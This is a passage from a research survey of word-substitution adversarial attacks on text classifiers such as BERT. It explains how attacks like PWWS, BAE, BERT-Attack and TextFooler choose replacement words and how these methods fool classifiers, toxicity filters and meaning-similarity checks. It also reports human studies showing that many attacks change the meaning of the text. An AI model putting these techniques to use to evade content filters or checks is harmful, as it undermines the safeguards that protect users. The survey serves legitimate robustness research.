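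With the new order, the attack needed to change fewer words. On IMDB reviews, PWWS lowered the accuracy of a convolutional network from 86.55% to 5.50% by replacing 3.81% of the words. Ranking words by saliency alone lowered accuracy to 9.64% and replaced 14.38% of them. However, PWWS has to test every synonym of every word before it makes its first change. It was also much less successful against classifiers with more than two classes, which kept between 53% and 58% accuracy on AG's News and Yahoo! Answers.

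PWWS also replaces names, places and numbers with others of the same type that are common in texts with a different label. In a negative film review, it changed the rating in "i gave this movie 1/10" to 7. The reviewer still tells people not to watch the film, so the review is negative overall, but the new rating contradicts the rest of it.

Six people labelled original and altered texts. For reviews that fooled the convolutional network, their accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that a machine had changed each text, and the average rose from 1.80 to 2.50. Ren and colleagues conclude that the changes are hard to perceive, but the altered texts looked more suspicious than the originals in all three tests.

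### More candidates and a particle swarm

WordNet has few synonyms for many words and none for some. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) instead used HowNet, a database that describes more than 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 basic units of meaning called sememes. Its program can replace one word with another if both are the same part of speech and each has a sense described by the same sememes. This gave 11 to 14 candidates per word on average, compared with about three from WordNet or from Alzantot and colleagues' method.

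Many of these candidates aren't synonyms. WordNet offered no substitutes for "pie", while HowNet offered more than 60, including "cheese", "ham" and "popcorn". Replacing "pie" with "ham" in a film review is probably valid, but it changes the meaning.

Zang and colleagues searched with particle swarm optimisation, a method inspired by flocks of birds. The program starts with 60 versions of the text. It stores the best form each version has had so far and the best form overall, judged by the classifier's confidence in the wrong label. In each round, a version may copy words from its own best form and from the overall best, and may get a random new substitution. Versions are more likely to copy from their own best forms in early rounds, so that the search explores many possibilities, and from the overall best in later rounds.

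The attack succeeded against BERT on 98.7% of IMDB reviews and 91.2% of one-sentence film reviews. More of the improvement over earlier attacks came from the extra candidates than from the swarm. With WordNet synonyms, a genetic search succeeded on 78.4% of the one-sentence reviews and the swarm on 80.9%. Switching the swarm from WordNet to HowNet raised its success rate by about ten points. Two rows in the paper's results, for different combinations of candidates and search, contain the same six numbers. At least one row is almost certainly a copying error, so a fuller comparison isn't possible.

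Zang and colleagues measured how many of their successes were valid. They asked people to label 200 altered one-sentence reviews from each attack on BERT. The labels matched the original for 72.0% of the reviews from their own attack, 74.5% from Alzantot and colleagues' and 66.5% from PWWS, compared with 90.0% for unaltered reviews. The differences between the attacks weren't statistically significant, but the match rates for all three were significantly lower than for unaltered text.

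They then relaxed the constraints on Alzantot and colleagues' attack. Its success rate against BERT rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but the share of successes that were valid fell from 74.5% to 56.5%. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of reviews for which the attack found a valid change, which fell from 49% to 47%. The higher success rate therefore came entirely from invalid texts. Against an LSTM, the share of reviews with a valid change rose from 44% to 54%.

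### Using BERT to suggest words

Attacks that take replacements from a fixed list of synonyms ignore context. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example of "the restaurant service was poor", in which such an attack might replace "poor" with "broke". To avoid such errors, Garg and Ramakrishnan used BERT to suggest replacements.

BERT is a masked language model, trained by hiding words in a huge amount of text and having it predict each hidden word from the words around it. It is very good at suggesting words that fit a sentence, but a word that fits can still change the sentence's meaning. If someone hides the last word of "the food was good", BERT may suggest "bad", because people write both sentences and the remaining words don't indicate which word was there.

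BAE hides one word at a time, starting with the words whose deletion most lowers the classifier's confidence, and takes BERT's 50 best suggestions for a replacement. It rejects suggestions that are a different part of speech from the original word or that lower the sentence's similarity to the original below 0.8. These checks can't reliably remove opposites, because two sentences that differ in one word may get a high similarity score whatever that word is. BAE can also insert words next to existing ones, such as changing "this film" to "this lovely film".

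BAE was much more effective when it inserted words as well as replacing them. On Amazon reviews, replacement alone lowered BERT's accuracy from 96% to 36%, while replacement and insertion together lowered it to 14%, compared with 30% for TextFooler. Garg and Ramakrishnan write that all versions of BAE almost always beat TextFooler, but against BERT, replacement alone did worse than TextFooler on six of the seven datasets.

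In the human check, three people labelled each text. On one of the datasets, they identified the original sentiment of 95.7% of unaltered texts, 85.2% of texts with BAE's replacements and 79.1% of texts altered by TextFooler. They also found BAE's texts more natural than TextFooler's. When BAE inserted words as well as replacing them, the labellers' accuracy fell even though the automatic similarity score rose, so Garg and Ramakrishnan concluded that the score is a poor measure of whether a text keeps its meaning.

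*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020), developed at about the same time, also uses BERT's suggestions but doesn't hide the original word. If "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", BERT might as easily suggest "dog". Leaving the word in place makes suggestions with a similar meaning more likely. It also means BERT has to process the text only once, instead of once for every word the attack tries to replace.

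The suggested replacements can still include opposites, so BERT-Attack removes known antonyms in sentiment classification. Its developers acknowledge that some suggestions are still antonyms or unrelated words. The following results are for attacks on BERT with IMDB reviews. The figures for the genetic attack, by Alzantot and colleagues, come from only 50 reviews.

| | Genetic attack | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
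|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after attack | 45.7% | 13.6% | 11.4% |
| Words changed | 4.9% | 6.1% | 4.4% |
| Queries per review | 6,493 | 1,134 | 454 |
| Seconds per review | 2,582 | 42 | 16 |

BERT-Attack was only slightly more successful than TextFooler here, but it needed less than half as many queries. It used nearly half of its 454 queries to rank the words in a 215-word review, at about one query per word.

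In the paper's human check, three people labelled each text, and their majority answer was correct for 91% of the original IMDB reviews and 85% of the altered ones. For entailment, accuracy fell from 90% to 70%, which contradicts the paper's statement that the changes don't mislead human judges. The researchers say this is because the two sentences in an entailment example often share words, so replacing a shared word makes the relationship harder to judge.

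### Comparing the attacks

All seven main attacks need access to the model's scores; label-only versions came later. Their success rates were measured on different models and under different constraints, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. Even the same attack can give very different results on datasets with the same name. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 13.6% in its own paper, but to 32.0% in Garg and Ramakrishnan's. The table's success rates for TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE are again calculated from accuracies before and after the attack.

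| Attack | Access | Source of candidates | Search method | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues | Scores | Counter-fitted GloVe neighbours that fit the context | Genetic algorithm | 97% (LSTM, IMDB) |
| TextBugger | Scores | Letter edits and GloVe neighbours | Important sentences, then words, then the best of up to five edits | 100% (Amazon AWS, IMDB); 60.1% (Perspective, toxic comments) |
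| TextFooler | Scores | Counter-fitted embedding neighbours | Words in order of the drop when deleted | 85.0% (BERT, IMDB) |
| PWWS | Scores | WordNet synonyms; names and numbers of the same type | Words in order of saliency and the best synonym's effect | 93.6% (convolutional network, IMDB) |
| Zang and colleagues | Scores | HowNet words with the same sememes | Particle swarm | 98.7% (BERT, IMDB) |
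| BERT-Attack | Scores | BERT's suggestions with the word visible | Words in order of the drop when masked | 87.5% (BERT, IMDB) |
| BAE, replacing and inserting | Scores | BERT's suggestions with the word hidden | Words in order of the drop when deleted | 81.2% (BERT, IMDB) |

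## The 2020 re-evaluation of synonym attacks

An attack can succeed more often by searching better or by accepting worse synonyms, and the papers that introduced the synonym attacks rarely distinguished these two effects. In 2020, two research groups compared attacks under more similar conditions and asked human readers stricter questions about the altered texts.

In January, Xu and colleagues proposed that a good adversarial text should fool the classifier, resemble the original, read fluently and keep its original label. They tuned each attack to lower the classifier's accuracy to about the same level, so that a weak attack couldn't look good just by changing very little. Then they paid people to judge the texts.

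On short Yelp reviews, TextFooler lowered an LSTM's accuracy from 97% to 74%. People found its texts as natural as unaltered reviews (74% against 72%), but they assigned the original sentiment to only 69% of them and the opposite sentiment to 21%, compared with 86% and 6% for unaltered reviews. HotFlip, a white-box attack that uses gradients to choose new words, did worse, at 57% and 27%. Xu and colleagues concluded that the attacks partly "cheat" by reversing the sentiment. If a review has become positive, a classifier that labels it positive is correct. The percentages are rough because people judged only 50 texts per attack at this level.

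### Four constraints

Later that year Morris and colleagues published a more detailed test. Two of them, Lanchantin and Qi, had also worked on DeepWordBug. They started with a definition. An altered version x′ of a correctly classified text x is a successful adversarial example if

G(F, x′) is true and C₁(x, x′), …, Cₙ(x, x′) are all true

Here F is the classifier, G is the attacker's goal (such as getting any wrong label) and each C is a constraint, a yes-or-no test that the new text must pass. Morris and colleagues sorted constraints into four kinds and illustrated them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

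| Constraint | What it requires | A version that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
| Grammaticality | The change adds no grammatical errors | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | The characters stay mostly the same, for example within a maximum edit distance | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
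| Non-suspicion | Readers don't suspect that someone has modified the text | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

The constraints on an attack depend on the attacker's purpose. Someone altering a plagiarised paper to get it past a plagiarism checker has to keep it grammatical. Someone sharing an illegal PDF doesn't need to avoid suspicion, because the people downloading it know it has been altered and don't mind.

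TextFooler and the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues are both designed to satisfy all four, but Morris and colleagues found many violations. In one film review, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". In other reviews, it produced "a grates, lanky flick" and "gargantuan character interaction".

### What readers and a grammar checker found

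To measure meaning preservation, Morris and colleagues took 100 successful adversarial texts from each combination of attack and dataset. Ten Mechanical Turk workers compared each text with its original, shown side by side with the differences highlighted, and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The researchers proposed that an acceptable text should average at least 4 ("agree").

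TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. Jin and colleagues had reported a much more favourable score for TextFooler on one-sentence film reviews, 0.91 out of 1. Morris and colleagues' raters gave it 3.37 on the same kind of review, which is 0.59 when their 1-to-5 scale is converted to a 0-to-1 scale. The two studies used texts that had fooled different classifiers, but the difference in what they asked raters probably mattered more. Jin and colleagues had asked two judges whether the sentences were similar, and people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when the meaning has changed.

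The new ratings have weaknesses too. On average, only about five of the ten raters chose the most common answer, and the researchers didn't include easy test questions to catch careless workers. They also don't report how people would rate a good human-written paraphrase, so the threshold of 4 is a matter of judgement. But the genetic attack's average is below the midpoint of 3, so it would still have failed with a slightly lower threshold.

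For grammar, they used LanguageTool, a free checker with thousands of rules. It found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors that people rarely make. For example, the checker's rule against phrases like "to knew" applied twice in the originals and 123 times in the altered versions. (The abstract says that 38% of the texts gained errors, which could be the figure for both attacks together, but the introduction says that the checker found 39% more errors, which is a different claim.)

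The true share of ungrammatical texts may be higher. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) found that LanguageTool misses most wrong verb forms.

The last test measured non-suspicion. Raters saw original and altered film reviews in random order and guessed which ones a computer had changed. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They identified 57% of the altered reviews, so a single rater had a 43% chance of mistaking an altered review for human writing. They also wrongly flagged 19% of the originals.

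Raters accepted some altered reviews far more often than others. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) reports some of the votes. Nine of ten raters accepted a review in which TextFooler had changed only "special" to "singular". Seven of ten rejected one in which "paper thin supporting characters" had become "paper lean favours qualities".

### Raising the thresholds

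TextFooler already had filters meant to prevent such changes, but they were looser than its paper suggests. The paper gives a minimum word similarity of 0.7, but the released program used 0.5, according to a comment in TextAttack's source code.

The program's sentence filter also contained a mistake. It measured similarity by the angle θ between the lists of numbers representing the two texts. The correct formula is 1 − θ/π, but the program left out the division by π. Its threshold of 0.5 therefore allowed angles only up to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, instead of the 90 degrees the correct formula would have allowed. This made the filter stricter, equivalent to a correctly calculated threshold of 1 − 0.5/π, or about 0.84.

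TextAttack's version of the filter follows the paper's pseudocode and compares each new text with the previous altered version. It also skips texts shorter than 15 words.

Morris and colleagues built a stricter version, called TFAdjusted, which keeps TextFooler's search method. They set its constraints as follows:

1. They showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing the first with the second generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. Based on the answers, they set the minimum word similarity at 0.9.
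2. With that limit in place, they generated texts at five sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had people rate 100 texts from each. At 0.98, people agreed on average that the meaning was the same.
3. They rejected any change for which LanguageTool found a new error.

The sentence-similarity thresholds of the two attacks aren't directly comparable, because TFAdjusted measures similarity with a version of BERT and TextFooler uses the Universal Sentence Encoder.

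The table compares the two attacks on BERT. SNLI and MultiNLI are entailment datasets, which the researchers didn't give to human raters.

| | IMDB | Yelp | One-sentence film reviews | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | | |
| Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | | |
| Texts with added errors, TextFooler | 52.8% | 61.2% | 28.3% | 26.7% | 20.1% |
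| Texts with added errors, TFAdjusted | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Success rate, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Success rate, TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |

The success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset. Raters also identified the altered film reviews less accurately, at 58.8%. The zeros for grammar follow from the third constraint and mean only that LanguageTool found no new errors.

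TextFooler's success rates on the three review datasets exactly match those implied by the accuracies in Jin and colleagues' paper, so they probably come from the original program, whereas TFAdjusted runs in TextAttack. When Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler in TextAttack on the one-sentence reviews, its success rate was 91.1% instead of 86.6%, a small difference compared with the fall to 10.6% with TFAdjusted.

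The paper also shows ten randomly chosen attack attempts on film reviews. TextFooler succeeded on nine and TFAdjusted on one. In that review, TextFooler changed "some clever bits" to "some clever smithereens", and TFAdjusted to "some clever traits". BERT's confidence in the original label was only 60.8%, the lowest of the ten, so a small change was enough.

### Which constraint made the difference

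To find out which constraint caused the fall, Morris and colleagues removed one at a time and ran TFAdjusted again.

| Constraint removed | IMDB | Yelp | One-sentence film reviews | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| Grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Sentence similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| Word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

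The word threshold caused most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Without it, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of IMDB reviews, slightly more than the original TextFooler, even with the sentence threshold still at 0.98. The grammar check made little difference once the other two filters were in place.

The word threshold matters so much because most of the words near a given word in the embedding space aren't synonyms. Chiang and Lee took words that TextFooler had replaced in news articles and looked up the 30 nearest neighbours of each. On average, WordNet listed only 1.2 of the 30 as synonyms. Another 1.6 were other forms of the same word, and 27.2 were neither. BERT's suggestions contained even fewer synonyms, 0.4 out of 30 with the original word hidden and 0.7 with it visible, as well as an occasional antonym. (Chiang and Lee swap BAE and BERT-Attack when they say which attack uses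 which method.)

WordNet synonyms can also be wrong, because many words have several senses. In "I highly recommend it", a suitable synonym for "recommend" is "commend", but WordNet also lists "urge" and "advocate" for another sense. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 replacements by PWWS, the attack that uses WordNet, and found that only 20% matched the original word's sense, while 75% matched a different one.

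These figures probably overstate the problem. A program assigned a sense to each word, and when it chose the wrong one, it could count a good synonym as bad. WordNet also leaves out many words that would fit the context. Even with a generous allowance for such errors, there would still be many replacements that no thesaurus user would choose.

### Separating the search from the constraints

TextFooler's paper reported a higher success rate than the genetic attack, with 99.7% against 97.0% on IMDB and 95.8% against 70.0% on SNLI. The difference may be due to TextFooler's looser constraints rather than a better search method. Its minimum word similarity was 0.5, while Morris and colleagues put the genetic attack's at 0.75.

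The genetic attack limits the distance between words instead of setting a minimum cosine similarity, but the two are equivalent. For embeddings u and v scaled to length 1,

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

so a squared distance of at most 0.5 is the same as a cosine of at least 0.75.

Another problem with the comparison is that the two attacks probably didn't have the same targets. The genetic attack's figures are identical to those that Alzantot and colleagues had published for their own classifiers.

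Morris and colleagues ran both search methods against the same BERT model, on 1,000 one-sentence film reviews, with identical constraints.

| Constraints | Search method | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | TextFooler's | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted's | TextFooler's | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| TFAdjusted's | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

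The genetic search did slightly better than TextFooler's search under both sets of constraints, so TextFooler's reported lead can't have come from its search method. The advantage of TextFooler's search is that it needs far fewer queries. Under the strict constraints, the genetic search used 164 times as many queries to raise the success rate by 1.4 points.

Such comparisons are easier if the parts of an attack are interchangeable. In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) describe software that builds every attack from four parts: a goal, a set of constraints, a transformation that proposes changes and a search method that chooses among them. They rebuilt 16 published attacks this way, including DeepWordBug, TextFooler and the genetic attack. A researcher can replace one part of an attack and keep the other three.

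Yoo and colleagues used this software for a larger comparison of search methods. Attacks need a search method because there are too many possible texts to test them all. If each of W words has T possible replacements, there are (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion for a 20-word review with five synonyms per word. Besides the methods from earlier attacks, they tested beam search, which tries every allowed change, keeps the best few versions (eight in the table below) and repeats from each. The table shows some of their results for BERT on one-sentence film reviews, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

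| Search method | Embedding neighbours | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in order of the drop when deleted (TextFooler's) | 17.0% (29) | 54.0% (40) | 53.6% (59) |
| Beam search | 21.8% (175) | 65.8% (303) | 81.2% (632) |
| Genetic | 21.8% (516) | 65.6% (1,063) | 80.0% (1,670) |
| Particle swarm | 21.8% (2,413) | 65.4% (2,078) | 82.4% (2,039) |

The source of the candidates affected the success rate more than the search method did. With embedding neighbours, all four methods were within five points of one another, while switching to WordNet or HowNet raised each method's success rate by at least 36 points. Beam search did as well here as the more elaborate methods and needed far fewer queries. The genetic search beat it in only one of the 15 combinations of model, dataset and candidates.

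TFAdjusted's low success rate gives only limited support to Morris and colleagues' statement that models are "relatively robust" to current synonym attacks when the changes must preserve meaning and grammar, because TFAdjusted considers only embedding neighbours. Yoo and colleagues, like TFAdjusted, required a word similarity of 0.9 for those neighbours, and got similarly low success rates. With WordNet synonyms and a sentence threshold of 0.9, more than half of the attacks on the same kind of review succeeded. Nobody rated those texts for meaning, and Chiang and Lee's findings suggest that many contain the wrong sense of a word, so the success rate for good synonyms is probably between the rates for the two kinds of attack.

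A failed search also doesn't prove that no suitable change exists. TFAdjusted replaces single words but doesn't rephrase sentences, and a threshold that works on average will reject some good synonyms. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that BERT's resistance to careful paraphrases was still unknown.

### Training on the altered texts

Researchers often justify attacks by saying that training on the altered texts will make classifiers more robust. Jin and colleagues had reported a modest benefit on film reviews. After they added texts altered by TextFooler to BERT's training data, BERT's accuracy under a new TextFooler attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7%.

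Morris and colleagues couldn't reproduce this. Starting from 9,595 training reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 altered texts and TFAdjusted produced 825. They added each set to the original data and trained BERT five times, with different random starting points. TextFooler's texts slightly lowered accuracy on normal reviews, while TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. Neither set made BERT significantly harder to attack. Because results varied so much between runs, they suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained a single model and seen an improvement by chance.

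TFAdjusted's better result may be due to the quality of its texts or to their number, since it added only a ninth as many. A fair test would have used equal numbers.

More intensive training does make a difference. In the TextAttack paper, Morris and colleagues replaced an LSTM's training texts with attacked versions, which they regenerated periodically to target the model's current weaknesses. Accuracy under TextFooler's attack rose from 2% to 30%, but accuracy on normal text fell from 77% to 62%. Part of this loss may have occurred because some alterations changed a text's sentiment, but the training still used the old label.

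### Attacking the similarity checks

The sentence filters in these attacks are also neural networks, and an attacker can fool them too. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, calls a text that fools the filter a second-order adversarial example. When such a text is counted as a successful attack, the filter made the mistake, not the classifier.

Morris attacked two similarity measures directly by replacing words with their antonyms. In one example, "Two men are sitting down" became "Two women are standing down", and the pair still had a Universal Sentence Encoder similarity of 0.93. In a film review, "may please those who love movies" became "may displease those who hate movies", and "young" became "old". The similarity was 0.92, above the minimum of 0.8 that TextBugger requires.

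To compare the measures, Morris ran a synonym attack and an antonym attack at many thresholds. A good filter lets the synonym attack succeed often before the antonym attack starts to succeed. Morris summarised this as a score from 0 to 1, with 1 for a perfect filter. The Universal Sentence Encoder scored between 0.38 and 0.73, depending on the classifier and dataset. BERTScore, which compares texts word by word using BERT's embeddings, scored between 0.29 and 0.59.

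Neither Universal Sentence Encoder nor BERTScore is a dependable test of meaning. Universal Sentence Encoder did better in all nine comparisons, though in one the scores were 0.383 and 0.382. BERTScore did better in two other tests, which measured how well each could separate true paraphrases from sentences that share most of their words but differ in meaning. It scored 0.66 and 0.71, against 0.61 and 0.64 for Universal Sentence Encoder, where guessing would score 0.5.

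The synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack at any given threshold, and Morris took this as a sign that most reported adversarial texts may be genuine. This inference is weak because the antonym attack had to replace at least three words, and many words have no antonym, so its success rate doesn't measure how many of an ordinary attack's texts changed meaning. Morris also cites the earlier human study as finding that the attacks preserve meaning "around 65% of the time", but that study reported average ratings, not percentages. The figure probably comes from dividing TextFooler's average rating of 3.28 by 5.

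Other automatic measures have similar problems. Xu and colleagues tried a BERT model trained to recognise acceptable sentences, but it classified nearly incoherent texts as acceptable. HotFlip's altered Yelp reviews scored 80 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap from translation research, but people called 81% of them bad paraphrases.

The measures predict suspicion even less well. Tonni and colleagues collected about 3,700 ratings of how likely it was that a computer had altered a film review, and compared them with 11 automatic scores. The strongest correlation was −0.14, so the best score accounted for about 2% of the variation in the ratings.

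## What human readers noticed, 2021–2023

Automatic scores do not predict well whether readers will find a text suspicious, so researchers have to ask readers directly. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), by Salijona Dyrmishi, Salah Ghamizi and Maxime Cordy, surveyed readers on a larger scale than earlier studies.

They first tabulated how 15 earlier papers on attacks had used human readers. Three papers, including the one on DeepWordBug, had used none. The other 12 had tested validity, but only six of them had also tested some aspect of naturalness. Five of those six had between two and six readers each. The sixth, TextBugger, had 297, who marked individual errors rather than judging whole texts. Their introduction says that 12 studies considered naturalness, but this contradicts their table and is probably the count for validity. The table also omits some work, such as the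 similarity ratings that Alzantot and colleagues collected from 20 volunteers.

### The questionnaire

The researchers used TextAttack to run nine attacks that change whole words. Six were TextFooler, PWWS, BAE, BERT-Attack, Zang and colleagues' particle swarm attack (PSO) and a faster version of Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack (FGA). The other three were a second genetic attack called IGA, a 2018 attack by Kuleshov and colleagues, and CLARE, which uses a masked language model to replace, insert and merge words. They left out misspellings because readers spot them easily and spelling checkers can reverse them, so the results don't apply to DeepWordBug, which misspells words.

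The target classifiers were versions of DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, trained on IMDB film reviews, one-sentence film reviews and Yelp reviews. The attacks fooled them with 25,283 texts, and the researchers chose 3,168 of these for the study. No text in the study had more than 50 words.

The readers were 378 adults, 200 of them from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. The questionnaire had three parts:

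1. Each reader saw five altered and five unaltered texts in random order, never two versions of the same text. They chose the sentiment, judged the grammar and clarity, and said whether a person had written the text or a computer had altered it. If they suspected a computer, they marked the words they thought it had changed.
2. They saw four more altered texts, learned how many words the attack had changed in each, and marked that many.
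3. They saw the same four texts next to the originals and judged whether the changes had added grammar errors or altered the meaning.

Readers learned at the start of the questionnaire that a program had replaced words in some texts, so they were more alert, and probably more suspicious, than people who come across a review online.

### How often the label survived

Readers mislabelled 28.14% of the altered texts and 11.22% of the unaltered ones, so the attacks account for only about 17 of the 28 percentage points. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the full 28.14% as the share of altered texts that readers would put in a different class from the original.

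The share of texts that the attacks spoiled could still be more than 17%, because readers sometimes pick the original label by mistake or by luck. Suppose the attacks reversed the sentiment of a share q of the texts and left the rest as easy to label as the originals. Then

0.8878 × (1 − q) + 0.1122 × q = 0.7186

and q is about 22%. If the attacks instead made those texts so confusing that readers had to guess, 0.5 replaces 0.1122 and q is about 44%. Either way, most of the altered texts kept their original sentiment.

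### What made readers suspicious

The attacks damaged naturalness much more. Readers thought a computer had altered 60.33% of the altered texts, compared with 21.43% of the unaltered ones. Native speakers suspected fewer of the altered texts (57.0%) than people with professional proficiency in English did (64.6%).

Readers found 45.28% of the changed words in the texts they suspected, and 52.38% when they knew how many words to look for. The attacks had changed so many words that marking words at random would have found roughly 23% of them, going by the paper's breakdown of the texts, so readers did more than twice as well as chance.

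Readers were most suspicious of unclear texts. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they rated "not clear", but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear", close to the rate for unaltered texts. The same person answered both questions about a text, so one answer may have influenced the other.

The paper also reports that readers were less suspicious of texts with grammar errors, which is probably a mistake. The questionnaire asked whether the text respected grammar rules, so "yes" meant no errors, but the researchers seem to have counted "yes" as reporting an error. Readers suspected 44.6% of the texts that got a "yes" and 73.0% of those that got a "no", so bad grammar probably made them more suspicious.

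This reading explains another odd result. By the researchers' count, CLARE's texts had the most errors when readers saw them alone but the fewest added errors when readers saw them beside the originals. BERT-Attack's results were the opposite. If the answers from the first test are reversed, both tests rank CLARE best and BERT-Attack worst.

### Keeping the label and keeping the meaning

The table gives the results for each attack. Readers rated clarity from 1 ("not clear") to 4 ("very clear"). They rated meaning preservation as 1 ("no"), 2 ("somehow"), 3 ("almost") or 4 ("yes").

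| Attack | Correct label | Suspected | Clarity | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered text | 88.8% | 21.4% | 3.44 | |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.70 | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.71 | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 3.06 | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 2.34 | 1.99 |
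| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 2.64 | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 2.88 | 1.70 |

For the first four attacks, the share of correct labels wasn't significantly different from that for unaltered text. TextFooler did well on validity, but it scored 2.47 for meaning preservation, about halfway between "somehow" and "almost". The gap was even wider for Kuleshov and colleagues' attack, which kept the label almost perfectly but scored only 2.09. An attack can pass the validity test and fail the stricter test of meaning preservation because a review can lose much of what it says about the acting, the plot or the food and still be recognisably negative.

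BAE and CLARE had a different weakness. Readers labelled their texts correctly only slightly more often than by guessing, though they suspected fewer of these texts than those from most other attacks. Both attacks take words from a language model, which suggests words that fit the sentence even if they change its meaning.

*Double Perturbation* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of each kind of failure. A review compared a film to "a bad high school production of grease". BAE changed "bad" to "great", which reads naturally but turns the criticism into something like praise, so the classifier's new label, positive, is arguably correct. The genetic attack produced "a naughty high school production of lubrication", which still isn't praise, but few people would believe a person wrote it.

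### How the choice of texts affects the averages

To cover small and large changes equally, the researchers divided the altered texts into bands by the share of words changed, from under 5% to 35–40%, and took up to 50 texts per band for each attack. This is a sensible way to study the effect of the amount changed, but the resulting averages don't reflect what an attack usually produces.

The answers were also spread unevenly across the levels of alteration. Of the 1,656 answers about altered texts in the first part, 27% concerned the most heavily altered band, and about half concerned texts with more than a quarter of their words changed. Among the answers about TextFooler's texts, 63% concerned texts changed that much. In Jin and colleagues' tests on one-sentence film reviews, TextFooler changed 16.7% of the words on average.

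Dyrmishi and colleagues found that as the share of changed words rose, readers became more suspicious and rated clarity and meaning preservation lower. So the 60.33% suspicion rate and TextFooler's 2.47 for meaning are probably worse than a typical successful attack would get. The share of correct labels didn't vary with the amount changed, so the validity results are less sensitive to this choice.

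FGA and IGA never change more than 20% of the words, so readers saw only their lighter alterations. FGA's suspicion rate of 46.5%, the lowest of the nine attacks, may be due more to that limit than to better synonyms.

### Judging one replacement at a time

Two years earlier, Hauser, Meng and colleagues had tested meaning preservation more strictly in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021). They attacked BERT with four methods on AG's News and short Yelp reviews, then showed Mechanical Turk workers individual word replacements, each with a few words of context and the changed word highlighted. The workers rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the change preserved the meaning, where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

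| Attack | Average rating | Replacements rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% |

The four attacks come in the same order here as in the later study, although the readers, texts and questions were different.

The wording of the task strongly affected the ratings. In a first trial that showed pairs of words without context, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning. Hauser and colleagues had to add a note that it wasn't enough for both words to fit the same sentence. This effect of wording may help explain why the papers that introduced the attacks reported much better ratings.

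An attack usually changes several words, and Hauser and colleagues counted a text as acceptable only if every replacement was. They estimated the share of acceptable texts as

Σ p(i) × vⁱ

where p(i) is the share of texts with i replacements and v is the share of replacements that people accept. With v at 24%, a text with one replacement has a 24% chance of passing, one with two has a 5.8% chance and one with three has a 1.4% chance. The result was about 4% for TextFooler and about 1% for BAE, which is the basis for their claim that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning.

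This calculation assumes that the quality of one replacement is unrelated to the quality of the others in the same text. If good replacements tend to occur together, more texts would pass. Hauser and colleagues concede that the assumption is false but argue that it makes them overestimate how many texts pass. They reason, plausibly, that readers judge a text with several changes more harshly than each change alone. They also note that most of the attacks choose a milder final replacement. This arguably leads to an underestimate instead, because in a text with only one replacement, that replacement is the final one. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but about three quarters of TextFooler's replacements failed even when counted individually.

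### Why the filters let bad replacements through

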